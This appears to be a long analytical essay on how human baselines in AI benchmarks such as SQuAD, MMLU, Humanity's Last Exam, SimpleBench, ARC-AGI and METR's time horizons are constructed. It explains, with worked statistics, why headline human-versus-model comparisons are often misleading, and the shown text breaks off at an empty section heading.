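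In the first version of SQuAD, the human score measured whether people agreed with each other. At least three workers selected the shortest stretch of text that answered a question. The researchers then treated one worker's choice as the human answer and the others' choices as the answer key. A worker who selected "in the late 1990s" when the others selected "late 1990s" would fail an exact match without having misread anything. The workers were also supposed to finish five questions in two minutes. Systems beat people by 8.3 points on exact match. A system trained on thousands of such answers can learn where the workers usually start and stop, and I suspect this explains much of the lead.

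Some of SuperGLUE's official answers were wrong. One passage says that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the answer key says it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, so a careful reader who answers no loses a point. Declerck and colleagues point out that a system can give the expected answer without good evidence by picking up accidental patterns shared by the training and test questions.

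The systems at the top of these leaderboards had also been trained specifically for the tasks. ChatGPT, which hadn't, scored 86.8 on BoolQ and only 58.0 on COPA, where guessing would get 50. In 2023, a reader could have concluded from one leaderboard that machines understood language better than people, then doubted it after a few minutes with the most famous chatbot. Today's general-purpose models are far stronger, so these rankings are out of date, but people still quote the human scores.

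### An expert in 57 subjects

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Hendrycks and colleagues, who introduced it in 2020, reported that online workers without special training scored 34.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. They estimated that experts would score about 89.8%.

Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy on MMLU without having a group of experts take the test. Some of the questions came from real exams, such as the US medical licensing exam, on which a test-taker at the 95th percentile scores around 87%. The researchers used the 95th-percentile score wherever they could find it, made an educated guess for the other subjects, and combined the results. They explained this, but people who cited the estimate rarely included the explanation.

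MMLU's estimate of expert performance describes someone who would score in the top 5% of candidates in medicine, law, accounting and every other subject at once, and no such person exists. The estimate makes some sense as a target, because a company that wants advice on 57 subjects could hire 57 people. But it is a poor basis for claiming that a model "beats human experts", since a model that scores 91% could trail the specialists in many subjects and make up for it in the rest. By early 2025 the leading models had passed 90%, and MMLU was no longer useful for comparing them.

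The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI responded with a harder test, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). It first had 3,000 questions at the limit of expert knowledge, and the final version has 2,500. Nature published the work as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

The often-reported score of about 90% for human experts on Humanity's Last Exam doesn't seem to come from any test of people. The experts recruited by its makers wrote and reviewed questions but didn't take the exam. The figure is close to the MMLU estimate, and somebody may have copied it from there, though that is a guess.

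It is unclear what the 90% would mean. A specialist whose field supplies 2% of the questions, and who answers 90% of those and 5% of the rest correctly, would score under 7% overall. A score of 90% makes sense only if each expert answers questions from their own field, and then it depends on how narrowly the fields are defined. With the narrowest definition, each question goes to the person who wrote it, and the human score is 100% by construction.

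The answer key is another reason for doubt. In July 2025, FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for science, checked the text-only questions in chemistry and biology. It estimated that published research directly contradicts the official answer to 29% of them. A later review for the exam's makers found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in a similar group of subjects. The lower figure may be nearer the truth, because FutureHouse relied partly on its own AI system to find the contradictions, and specialists do argue about obscure facts. Even at 18%, a chemist who knew the literature perfectly couldn't reach 90%.

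The exam is still useful for comparing models, but nobody can say how far their scores are from a person's. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reported 48.4% for Google's Gemini 3, against 8% or less for the models of early 2025.

### Nine people

SimpleBench has over 200 multiple-choice questions that require only a high-school education. They cover objects moving through space and time, social situations, and trick wording. The nine people tested averaged 83.7%.

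The makers used to add that this beat every model they had tested, including Anthropic's Claude Fable at 81.9%. To see how much that comparison could bear, suppose that the nine scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, which is an assumption. The 95% interval around the average is then

83.7 ± 2.31 × 10/√9 = 83.7 ± 7.7

or roughly 76% to 91%. (The multiplier is 2.31, not the usual 1.96, because with nine people the standard deviation is itself uncertain.) Claude Fable's score is well inside the interval. With the same spread, it would take about 120 people before a gap of 1.8 points stood out from the noise.

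That calculation treats the questions as fixed. If we care about everyday reasoning in general, the 200 questions are also a sample, and an accuracy of 81.9% has an interval of about 5 points either way. Asking a model every question five times, as SimpleBench does, averages out variation in its answers but doesn't reduce the uncertainty from having only 200 questions.

The makers mention their "small sample". They have since struck out the sentence about Claude Fable, along with the words "Still Surpasses" in the site's motto about human reasoning and frontier models, presumably because a newer model scored higher. But nine people are too few to establish a two-point gap in either direction. A model would need to score in the nineties before this baseline could support the claim that it beats the average person.

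### Choosing questions that models fail

SimpleBench describes itself as a benchmark on which ordinary people outperform the best models. That is an odd thing to put in a definition, because it is a result and can stop being true. It also suggests that people who want a hard test for AI build one by looking for questions that AI gets wrong.

Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to Humanity's Last Exam. Its makers tried each question on leading models and had a formal rule to reject any that a model answered correctly (University of Sydney, 2026). This rule made high scores very unlikely, and the first published scores were 2.7% for GPT-4o, 4.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 8% for o1. The scores were probably above zero because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next.

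The filter can create a gap between people and machines where there was none. Suppose experts draft 1,000 questions on which a model and a group of experts would do equally well.

| | Experts right | Experts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 400 | 200 |
| Model wrong | 200 | 200 |

Suppose a model and a group of experts each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. Removing every question the model got right leaves 400, of which the experts answered 200 correctly and the model none. The experts now lead by 50 percentage points instead of being tied, and the test has lost the 200 questions that the model got right and the experts got wrong.

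The filter also affects comparisons between models. If a second model would also get 600 of the original 1,000 questions right, but its mistakes were unrelated to the first model's, it would score about 60% on the filtered exam. People following the leaderboard would see a jump from 0% to 60% and take it for great progress, even though the second model is no better than the first. The real effect is smaller because models share many of their mistakes. It may well account for part of the early rise in scores on Humanity's Last Exam, though not the whole rise.

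A filtered test can still be evidence against the claim that models are like people, if models fail questions on it that nearly everyone gets right. But it doesn't show whether models or people are better at answering questions.

### Sixteen right answers in a row

Google DeepMind built a test of this sort, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). Its title plays on that of the earlier exam, and its questions are meant to be elementary. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

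A draft question qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Reviewers also had to agree that people could solve it easily with common sense or perception, and that a wrong answer would look absurd. At first, this human baseline was only assumed.

This filter is much weaker than the one for Humanity's Last Exam. If each of the five models were right 99% of the time on every question, about 18% of questions would still get at least one wrong answer across the 20 attempts, four per model (1 − 0.99²⁰). Those questions would be no harder than the rest, and the models would score 99% on them when retested. So the selection lowers models' scores only to the extent that their mistakes are repeatable. The panel consisted of older models, two each from Google and Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If newer models share their predecessors' weaknesses, this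 might give OpenAI's a slight advantage.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 questions, grouped in families of four with a seed question and three variations. The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. There is also a stricter score, in which a model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four attempts, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. The top five averaged 85.8% on this score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the best at 92.4%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got 73.7%, and the weakest model got 18.6%.

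It is tempting to read this as "the best AI fails one easy task in thirteen". Before drawing any conclusion about people, though, we should ask how a person would do. Someone who is right 99% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would pass

0.99¹⁶ ≈ 85%

of the families, almost exactly the average of the five leading models.

The people Google tested averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, not 99%. Faisal reports this average, and also that four raters tried each seed question and at least three of the four answered correctly on every seed in the final set. Across 136 seeds, a 90.8% average comes to 494 correct answers out of 544, so 50 of the "easy" seeds had one wrong answer each.

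If anything, 90.8% slightly overstates human accuracy, because the same answers were used to select the questions and to calculate the average. Suppose that people had an 87.5% chance of getting any draft question right. Keeping only the questions that at least three of four raters got right would raise the measured average to about 91%, but a new group of raters would average 87.5% on those questions. If instead the discarded questions were harder than the others, a new group would do nearly as well as the first. The right figure for new people is therefore probably between 87% and 91%.

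GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on a single attempt. On questions selected because they were easy for people and at least one model had gotten them wrong, the best model made about a quarter as many errors as the average rater. The comparison is imperfect because the raters saw only the seed questions, while the models also answered variations. The raters may also have been careless after so much repetitive counting. Still, it would be wrong to say that models fail on these questions where the average person succeeds. The claim does hold for a panel of the four raters deciding by majority, because the filter kept only seeds that most of them answered correctly.

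We also can't work out the human score on the strict measure from the single attempts. If the raters' errors were independent, 90.8% accuracy would mean passing only 21% of families (0.908¹⁶), but errors usually aren't independent. At 97.8% accuracy, GPT-6.2 Astra would pass just 70% of families if its errors were independent. It passed 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated in a few families, where it gets roughly three answers in ten wrong. If people's errors were equally concentrated, they would pass about 68%. To measure the human score directly, someone would have to ask the same people the same questions four times, and they would remember their earlier answers.

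The strict score is still useful for deciding whether software can run unsupervised, which is the main use Kelly and colleagues have in mind. They also found that 73% of all wrong answers were failures of visual perception, and that extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text. These findings help developers decide what to work on, and suggest that the remaining mistakes aren't the kind a tired person makes.

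### Keys that people dispute

The answer keys for all these tests are supposed to be right, apart from some errors. On questions about humour or morals, the key may be only somebody's opinion. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) checked nine such benchmarks in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*. Seven came from BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tasks for language models, and two tested theory of mind. The researchers gave 30 questions from each benchmark to 117 people online, who agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time.

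| Benchmark | Agreement with the key |
|---|---|
| Simple ethical questions | 88% |
| Fantasy reasoning | 73% |
| Irony identification | 73% |
| Dark humour detection | 73% |
| Moral permissibility | 72% |
| Social IQA (everyday social situations) | 68% |
| Social support | 45% |

On the social support task, which asks whether a remark is supportive, people agreed with the answer key less often than chance. For example, "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is labeled unsupportive in the key, but people gave it an average rating of 69 on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is definitely supportive.

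If people matched such a key 70% of the time and a model matched it 90% of the time, the model would look superhuman only because it agreed more often with whoever wrote the key. It would also be less like people than a model that scored 70% by giving the answers people give. Ying and colleagues therefore want tests of whether AI is humanlike to use human responses as the key, including the spread of responses where people disagree. They don't extend this to subjects like mathematics, where copying human errors would be pointless.

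The study's numbers are less damaging to some of the benchmarks than they first appear. It collected about ten responses per question, and if each person has a 73% chance of agreeing with the key on every question, the majority of ten people will agree with it about nine times in ten. So 73% agreement is compatible with a key that mostly records the majority view, and only the social support benchmark's key clearly fails to do so. The study also changed the format by having people move a slider for each possible answer instead of picking one. This measures doubt better but may have produced some disagreements that a multiple-choice test wouldn't. Even so, 73% is far below the 100% agreement that a leaderboard reader would assume.

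Ying and colleagues also remark that a surprising number of tests inspired by psychology are presented as measures of humanlike performance without any human data. This is consistent with what Sarıtaş and colleagues found in theory-of-mind research.

### Four doctors and an old model

Medicine has a longer record of testing machines against people, and the groups of people are small there too. In 2020, Nagendran and colleagues reviewed 81 studies that compared image-reading AI with clinicians. According to 61 of the abstracts, the AI did at least as well as the clinicians. The median comparison group had four experts. With the same assumed 10-point spread as before, the interval around the average of four people extends about 16 points either way, so a study of that size could easily miss a real difference between a good system and a mediocre one.

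Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) followed that review's example in *Frontier Lag*, a much larger audit of the machines' side of the comparison. They searched for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 18,574 that evaluated language models in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning. They ranked the tested models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and compared each paper's model with the best one publicly available at the time of testing.

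The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart in 2025. This lag was growing by about 4 points a year. Yet Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. Among papers on models that can reason at length before answering, only 21.2% reported whether reasoning was switched on.

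The size of the gap is uncertain, because only 18.4% of the papers gave the date of their tests and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the others. For the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the typical model was still behind the best one, but the median gap was 3.52 points, a third of the headline figure. This gap may be smaller because researchers who report dates are more careful to use recent models, or because the estimated dates are often too late, which would make the models in the other papers look more outdated than they were when tested.

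Gringras and Salahshoor say they don't know whether any particular result would change with a newer model. But testing an old model is more likely to understate how well current models compare with humans than to overstate it. If an old model beat a fairly tested group of doctors, the best current model very probably would too, whereas an old model's loss is weak evidence about the current one, even if the researchers tested a thousand doctors.

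## ARC puzzles: the average person, the best person and the panel

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles meant to test whether a system can work out a rule it hasn't met before. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver then sees a new grid and has to apply the rule to it, getting every cell right. Real grids have up to 30 cells on a side, but this made-up example has three. In it, 0 is an empty cell, the other digits are colours, and a slash starts a new row.

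| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 0 3 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 3 0 |
| Example 2 | 0 0 0 / 5 0 0 / 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 5 0 0 |
| Test | 0 0 8 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 2 | ? |

Coloured cells fall, so the 8 should drop until it lands on the 2, which gives 0 0 0 / 0 0 8 / 0 0 2. The 8 could also arguably fall to the bottom and cover the 2, since neither example shows a collision. ARC Prize (2025), the nonprofit that runs competitions on these puzzles, acknowledges that some real puzzles are also ambiguous, and allows two answers per puzzle partly for that reason.

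ARC Prize describes the puzzles as easy for humans and hard for AI. How easy they are depends a lot on which humans it means.

### Five puzzles each

*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,729 people on the original collection of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1 (for artificial general intelligence). The participants were online workers who earned $10 for trying five random puzzles, with a possible $1 bonus. The study covered 400 training puzzles and 400 harder evaluation puzzles, with 10 to 12 people on each. Participants had up to three attempts at each puzzle and learned after each attempt whether it was right.

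| Attempts allowed | Average person, training | Average person, evaluation | Evaluation puzzles that somebody solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 59.9% | 47.8% | 95.8% |
| Two | 72.6% | 60.2% | 97.8% |
| Three | 76.2% | 64.2% | 98.8% |

For 790 of the 800 puzzles across both sets, at least one person found the solution within three attempts. The averages are less certain than they look, because about a quarter of the people on the evaluation set quit early. The 64.2% average would have fallen to 55.9% if they had failed every puzzle they skipped, and risen to 68.9% if they had solved them all.

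The average also describes few participants well. If everyone had a 64.2% chance of solving each evaluation puzzle, about 11% of people would solve all five and fewer than 1% would solve none. But 33.8% solved everything they tried and 16.7% solved nothing. Some of that spread comes from participants who quit after a puzzle or two, but people evidently differ a great deal in their ability to solve these puzzles.

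LeGris and colleagues compared people's mistakes with those of two systems from 2024, one built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one that had GPT-4o write thousands of small programs per puzzle. Wrong answers with the right dimensions differed from the correct grid by about 19% on average, for people and for both systems. People's wrong answers differed from the systems' by about 25%, which LeGris and colleagues take as a sign that people and systems made different kinds of mistakes. The 25% figure would be more informative alongside the difference between one person's wrong answers and another's, which might be just as large.

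On the evaluation set, 26.5% of people's wrong answers had the wrong grid dimensions, against about 10% for Claude and 8% for GPT-4o. People were also more likely to submit a copy of one of the grids they had been shown. A second attempt raised people's average by 12 points and GPT-4o's by 3.5, but the comparison isn't quite equal, because people knew their first answer was wrong, whereas the GPT-4o system chose its answers in advance.

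With two attempts, the GPT-4o system solved 42% of the evaluation puzzles. A puzzle counted as solved by people if any of the ten or so who tried it succeeded. By that measure, people solved 225 puzzles that the system didn't, and it solved only two that they didn't. Its gap with the average person was smaller, at 18 percentage points.

### Two solvers out of nine

ARC Prize wanted its own human data for the next version. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) describe in *ARC-AGI-2* how 407 people came to supervised 90-minute sessions and earned $115 to $150, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. A puzzle could go into the benchmark only if at least two people solved at least one part of it within two attempts.

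When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, it published two human scores for each version. The "human panel (at least 2 humans)" scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1 and 100% on ARC-AGI-2, while the average scores were 64.2% and 60%. People mostly quote the 100%, which was guaranteed because ARC Prize had removed the puzzles that fewer than two people could solve.

The origin of the 98% is unclear. A LessWrong post, *arc agi 2 human baseline surpassed updated*, traces it to one of two people who each tried all 100 private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and scored 97% and 98%. If so, the table puts one person's score next to a panel's and makes the harder test look like the slightly easier one. But according to ARC Prize's note under the table, the figure came from the public puzzles, which better fits LeGris and colleagues' panel score of 97.8%. The note also states that every score was based on two attempts,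 although the 64.2% was based on three.

The average for ARC-AGI-2 is also hard to determine. Chollet and colleagues report that people solved 62% of the puzzles they tried, including ones that were later dropped, and 66% of those that were kept. If each puzzle counts equally, the figure is 75%. These figures include easy training puzzles that aren't used to score models. For the semi-private puzzles, which are used for the leaderboard, the LessWrong post gives an estimate from a chart in the paper that about 4.8 people solved each one. Nine or ten people usually tried each puzzle, so the average person would score about 50%.

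People could probably do better than the human average suggests. They had a fixed 90 minutes and earned $5 per solution, so they could make the most money by skipping anything that looked hard. Chollet and colleagues counted a puzzle as an attempt if someone viewed it for more than five seconds, so skipping it after that lowered the average.

The two-solver rule also let in some very hard puzzles by luck. Suppose only one person in nine can solve a puzzle, and nine people try it. The chance that at least two of them succeed is

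1 − (8/9)⁹ − 9 × (1/9) × (8/9)⁸ ≈ 26%

so about a quarter of such puzzles would pass as "easy for humans".

### Five people and ten puzzles

Suppose that five people try the same ten puzzles, and each of them solves six.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | ✓ | | 60% |
| Ben | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | | | | 60% |
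| Cem | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ | | | 60% |
| Dee | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | | ✓ | | | 60% |
| Eva | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | | ✓ | | | ✓ | 60% |

The average person and the best person both score 60%, but at least one person solves each puzzle, so the panel as a whole scores 100%. The panel's score drops to 80% if a puzzle counts as solved only when at least two people solve it, and to 50% if a majority must.

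Now a model solves eight of the ten puzzles, beating everyone at the table by 20 points. A company could use this result to call the model superhuman, while a critic could use the same result to call it subhuman because it failed two puzzles that humans can solve. If the benchmark's makers then applied the two-solver rule, they would drop puzzles 9 and 10. The average person's score would rise to 70% and the panel's would stay at 100%, although nobody had solved any more puzzles.

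By March 2025, an early version of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, above the human average in ARC Prize's table and far below the panel's score.

Pooling results also inflates machine scores. Chollet and colleagues report that the best entry in the 2020 competition solved 20% of the private puzzles, while all the entries together solved 49%, a figure nobody would have described as AI's score.

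LeGris and colleagues treat the panel score as evidence of what people can do in principle, as opposed to how an online worker does for $10. The score also shows that the puzzles can be solved. But it measures the competence of a group, and the LessWrong post's author knows of nobody who has scored 100% on the 120 semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

### Counting moves

The third version consists of small video games. A player sees a 64 × 64 grid, has a few keys and can click on cells, but gets no instructions, so finding out how to win is part of the test. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced 135 of these games, each with several levels. Finishing a level isn't enough for full marks, because the score also depends on how many actions it took. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the model scores

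*S* = (*h*/*a*)²

up to a small bonus for beating the baseline. Twice as many actions as the baseline earn 25%, and ten times as many earn 1%. Later levels weigh more and unfinished ones earn nothing, so a model that finishes four levels out of five can get at most 67% for the game. Only moves count, and a model can think for as long as it likes between them.

The baseline comes from members of the public who played at a test centre in San Francisco. There were 486 of them, according to the paper, with ten assigned to each game. Each received $115 to $140 for 90 minutes, plus $5 for each game they completed. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people finished every level on their first try.

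For each level, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* ranks the people who finished by how many actions they took. The baseline is the middle person's count, or the higher of the middle two. The ranking excludes people who didn't finish, so if only four out of ten do, the "median" human is the third best of ten. ARC Prize first used the second-best player, an even stricter standard, but changed this after finding that a lucky early choice could set a baseline that good players couldn't match.

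At launch, ARC Prize announced that humans could solve 100% of the games and that the leading AI systems scored below 1%. The best system, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The human figure is the share of games that at least two people finished, which the selection rule again guaranteed would be 100%, whereas the models' score also depends on efficiency. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* has results for the 25 public games, which are easier by design. People finished 145 of 342 attempts at these games, or 42%. Everyone who tried the game r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35.

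momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, complains that ARC Prize never worked out what an average person would score under its own rules, and guesses 40% to 80% from the paper's graphs. Even the bottom of that range is far above 0.50%, so people really were well ahead in March 2026. momom2's objection to the squaring is also fair, in that it makes poor performances hard to tell apart. A model that finished every level in three times the baseline number of actions would score 11%, which most readers would take for near-total failure.

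The most consequential objection concerned memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the company's GPT-5.6 Sol did much better when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. No leading model had got past the first level of cd82, a public game, under the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with OpenAI's setup.

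ARC Prize was strict because the software around a model can contain a lot of human insight about a particular game. One such program raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0.0% on another. But letting a model keep its own train of thought doesn't give it human insight about a particular game. The people in San Francisco remembered what they had tried a minute earlier, so matched conditions would let the model remember too.

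ARC Prize now reports both setups, and the difference can be large. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own memory features. With those features and the most reasoning, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while people cost about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

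### Where models stand now

These are some of the model scores from ARC Prize's *Results* in late November 2026, with the human figures for comparison.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Average person | 60.2% | About 50–60% | Not reported |
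| Panel | 97.8% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-6.2's 100% on ARC-AGI-3 also relied on OpenAI's memory features, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

The strongest models now score far above the average person on the first two versions, and people quitting or skipping puzzles can't explain a gap that large. On ARC-AGI-2 the models still score a few points below the panel, but they may be better than every individual who has taken the test. Ten models score exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so that version has reached its ceiling, and I suspect any puzzles they all miss are flawed.

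The people attempted the puzzles without preparation, but the models had probably trained on similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Gemini 3, while solving ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, referred to the digit 3 as green and 6 as magenta. These colours match ARC's colour code, although the prompt contained neither the code nor the name of the test. ARC Prize believes that developers' training data now includes a great many puzzles of this kind. The models do solve more puzzles, so the claim about their level of performance still holds, but the scores are weaker evidence of how either group would handle a type of puzzle it had never seen.

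### Levels tied to the world's population

Online workers and visitors to a test centre in San Francisco are both odd samples of humanity. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* proposes to measure AI against everyone. If *p* is the share of the world's population that would answer a question correctly, the question's level is

*L* = −log_*B*(*p*)

With a base *B* of 10, a question is at level 0 if everyone can answer it, level 1 if one person in ten can, and level 2 if one in a hundred can. An AI system would get a separate level for each of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge.

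Nobody has tested a representative sample of the world, so the researchers extrapolate. They start from school and reasoning tests with known success rates for some group of people. For each question, they give a language model its text, the correct answer, the group's success rate and a description of the group. The model then estimates how many people in the world would succeed, allowing for things like age, schooling, health and language.

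To check the method, the researchers had models predict a whole sample's success rates from those of one subgroup, such as younger participants. On ICAR, a reasoning test, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with 6.8 points for the subgroup's unadjusted rates. On TIMSS, an international test of school maths and science, the predictions were off by 12 to 16 points. Their correlation with the true rates was about 0.5 to 0.7, lower than the unadjusted rates' correlation of about 0.83. TIMSS is the more relevant check because it spans dozens of countries and the method is meant to apply to the whole world. Both checks were easier than the real task because each subgroup was part of the sample that the model had to predict.

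The researchers hope that better models will close the gap. Until then, *p* is an assumed baseline, though a better documented one than most.

The levels also need work. They come from a language model that rates each question's demands against written criteria, and the ratings don't always match what people find hard. When the researchers fitted *B* separately for each ability, it came out at about 32 for the volume of material, 5 for knowledge and close to 1 for comprehension. A base close to 1 means that questions with a higher rating are hardly any harder for people. Among questions about other people's minds, those rated harder even came out easier, which the researchers attribute to having few examples. They also left out every question that needs a picture, so ARC can't yet be placed on the scales.

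The proposal also doesn't get rid of the panel. A level describes one question at a time, and a different 1% of people may succeed on each level-2 question. One might need a chemist and the next a tax lawyer. A system that answered all of them would match a panel of specialists and might outscore every living person.

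## Skilled work: human time and human output as the measure

A percentage score is a poor summary of skilled work, because a one-line fix and a week's project each count as one item. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, measures each task by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used these times to give each model a time horizon, the length of task, in human time, that the model succeeds at in 50% of attempts. In March 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the longest horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. An expanded version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes.

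### From human times to a horizon

The study used 170 tasks, mostly in software. People take about three seconds to identify which of four files is a shell script, nine minutes to fix the input files of a molecular simulation, and 56 minutes to write a program that converts data from one format to another. Speeding up a trading program with custom code for graphics chips takes about eight hours.

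METR pays people to do the tasks and records how long they take. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, it counts as a four-hour task. Each model then tries each task about eight times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

*p* = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the model's horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and the chance of success is 50%.

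For a model with a 50% horizon of one hour and a *β* of 0.8, the formula gives a 75% chance of success on a 15-minute task and a 25% chance on a four-hour task. The chance reaches 80% when the task is about 11 minutes long. The real models were similar, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a person, though people often take it for the length of time an AI system can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that when AI agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. An AI system's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean even odds on each one. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it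 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Baseliners who failed or gave up

METR recruited professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks as baseliners. They had about five years' experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating, and paid bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other baseliners. For the tasks that take a few seconds, METR timed its own staff, who succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts.

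The professionals failed much more often on the longer tasks. The main text of the expanded paper reports 286 successes in 558 attempts, but an appendix gives the number of attempts as about 460, so the failure rate was roughly between 38% and 49%.

METR left these failures out when it calculated task lengths. Kwa and colleagues explain that people often failed for reasons that don't apply to a model. Some lacked the right expertise, and others seemed to get bored or interrupted. The pay also encouraged people to guess or give up on a hard task and move to one where they expected to earn more, much as ARC Prize's payment of $5 per puzzle encouraged skipping.

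Leaving out failed human attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose three people try a task. One finishes in two hours, one finishes in eight, and the third gives up after six. METR would take the geometric mean of the two successful times and call it a four-hour task. If the third person would have needed 16 hours, the geometric mean of all three times would be 6.3 hours. A model that solves the task therefore gets too little credit. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

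METR also estimated a horizon for the human baseliners. It came to only about 1.5 hours, even though they could spend up to eight hours on a task. Taken literally, this would mean that o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes, had already overtaken the professionals who set the standard. Kwa and colleagues think 1.5 hours is too low, because the pay gave so many people a reason to quit tasks.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that METR should use human success rates, since people also succeed less often as tasks get longer. If professionals finish only 30% of eight-hour tasks, a model that finishes 40% is outperforming them, even though its 50% horizon is below eight hours. This is the right comparison for claims about a model's level of ability. But if the human success rate is low because people left for easier money, the comparison would make models look better than they are.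 Paying people by the hour to keep trying would give a fairer baseline.

### Contractors and maintainers

Baseliners start each task with no knowledge of the project, unlike most people at work. To see how much this matters, METR recorded how long the maintainers of one of its own codebases (the programmers who look after the code) took to fix real problems in it. It also asked outside contractors to fix four of the same problems, and the maintainers graded the contractors' work as they would a colleague's.

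| Problem | Maintainer | Contractor | Grade for the contractor's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crash over a missing file | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | Usable as it was |
| A change to a statistical calculation | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | Needed changes first |
| A small fix (the contractor had a slightly different version) | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | Usable as it was |
| Comments to add in ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | Usable, with small flaws |

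The contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The contractors had to ask what some of the tools were, while the maintainers already knew where to look. If the same ratio applied everywhere, a model with a one-hour horizon measured against contractors would have one between 3 and 12 minutes measured against maintainers.

The models' results on these problems fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. Adding the comments took a maintainer less than five minutes, but three models from 2024 made about 30 attempts and never succeeded. They could use the tools but had trouble with the wider context of the codebase. METR designed its regular tasks to need little context, so the ratio of contractors' times to maintainers' times should be smaller there. It recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours.

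Four contractors are too few to estimate the ratio precisely, but a factor of five or more is hard to attribute to chance. The difference also matters for claims about jobs, because a company can use METR's times more or less as they are if it wants to replace freelancers, but not if it wants to replace the programmer who wrote the system.

### If everyone were twice as fast

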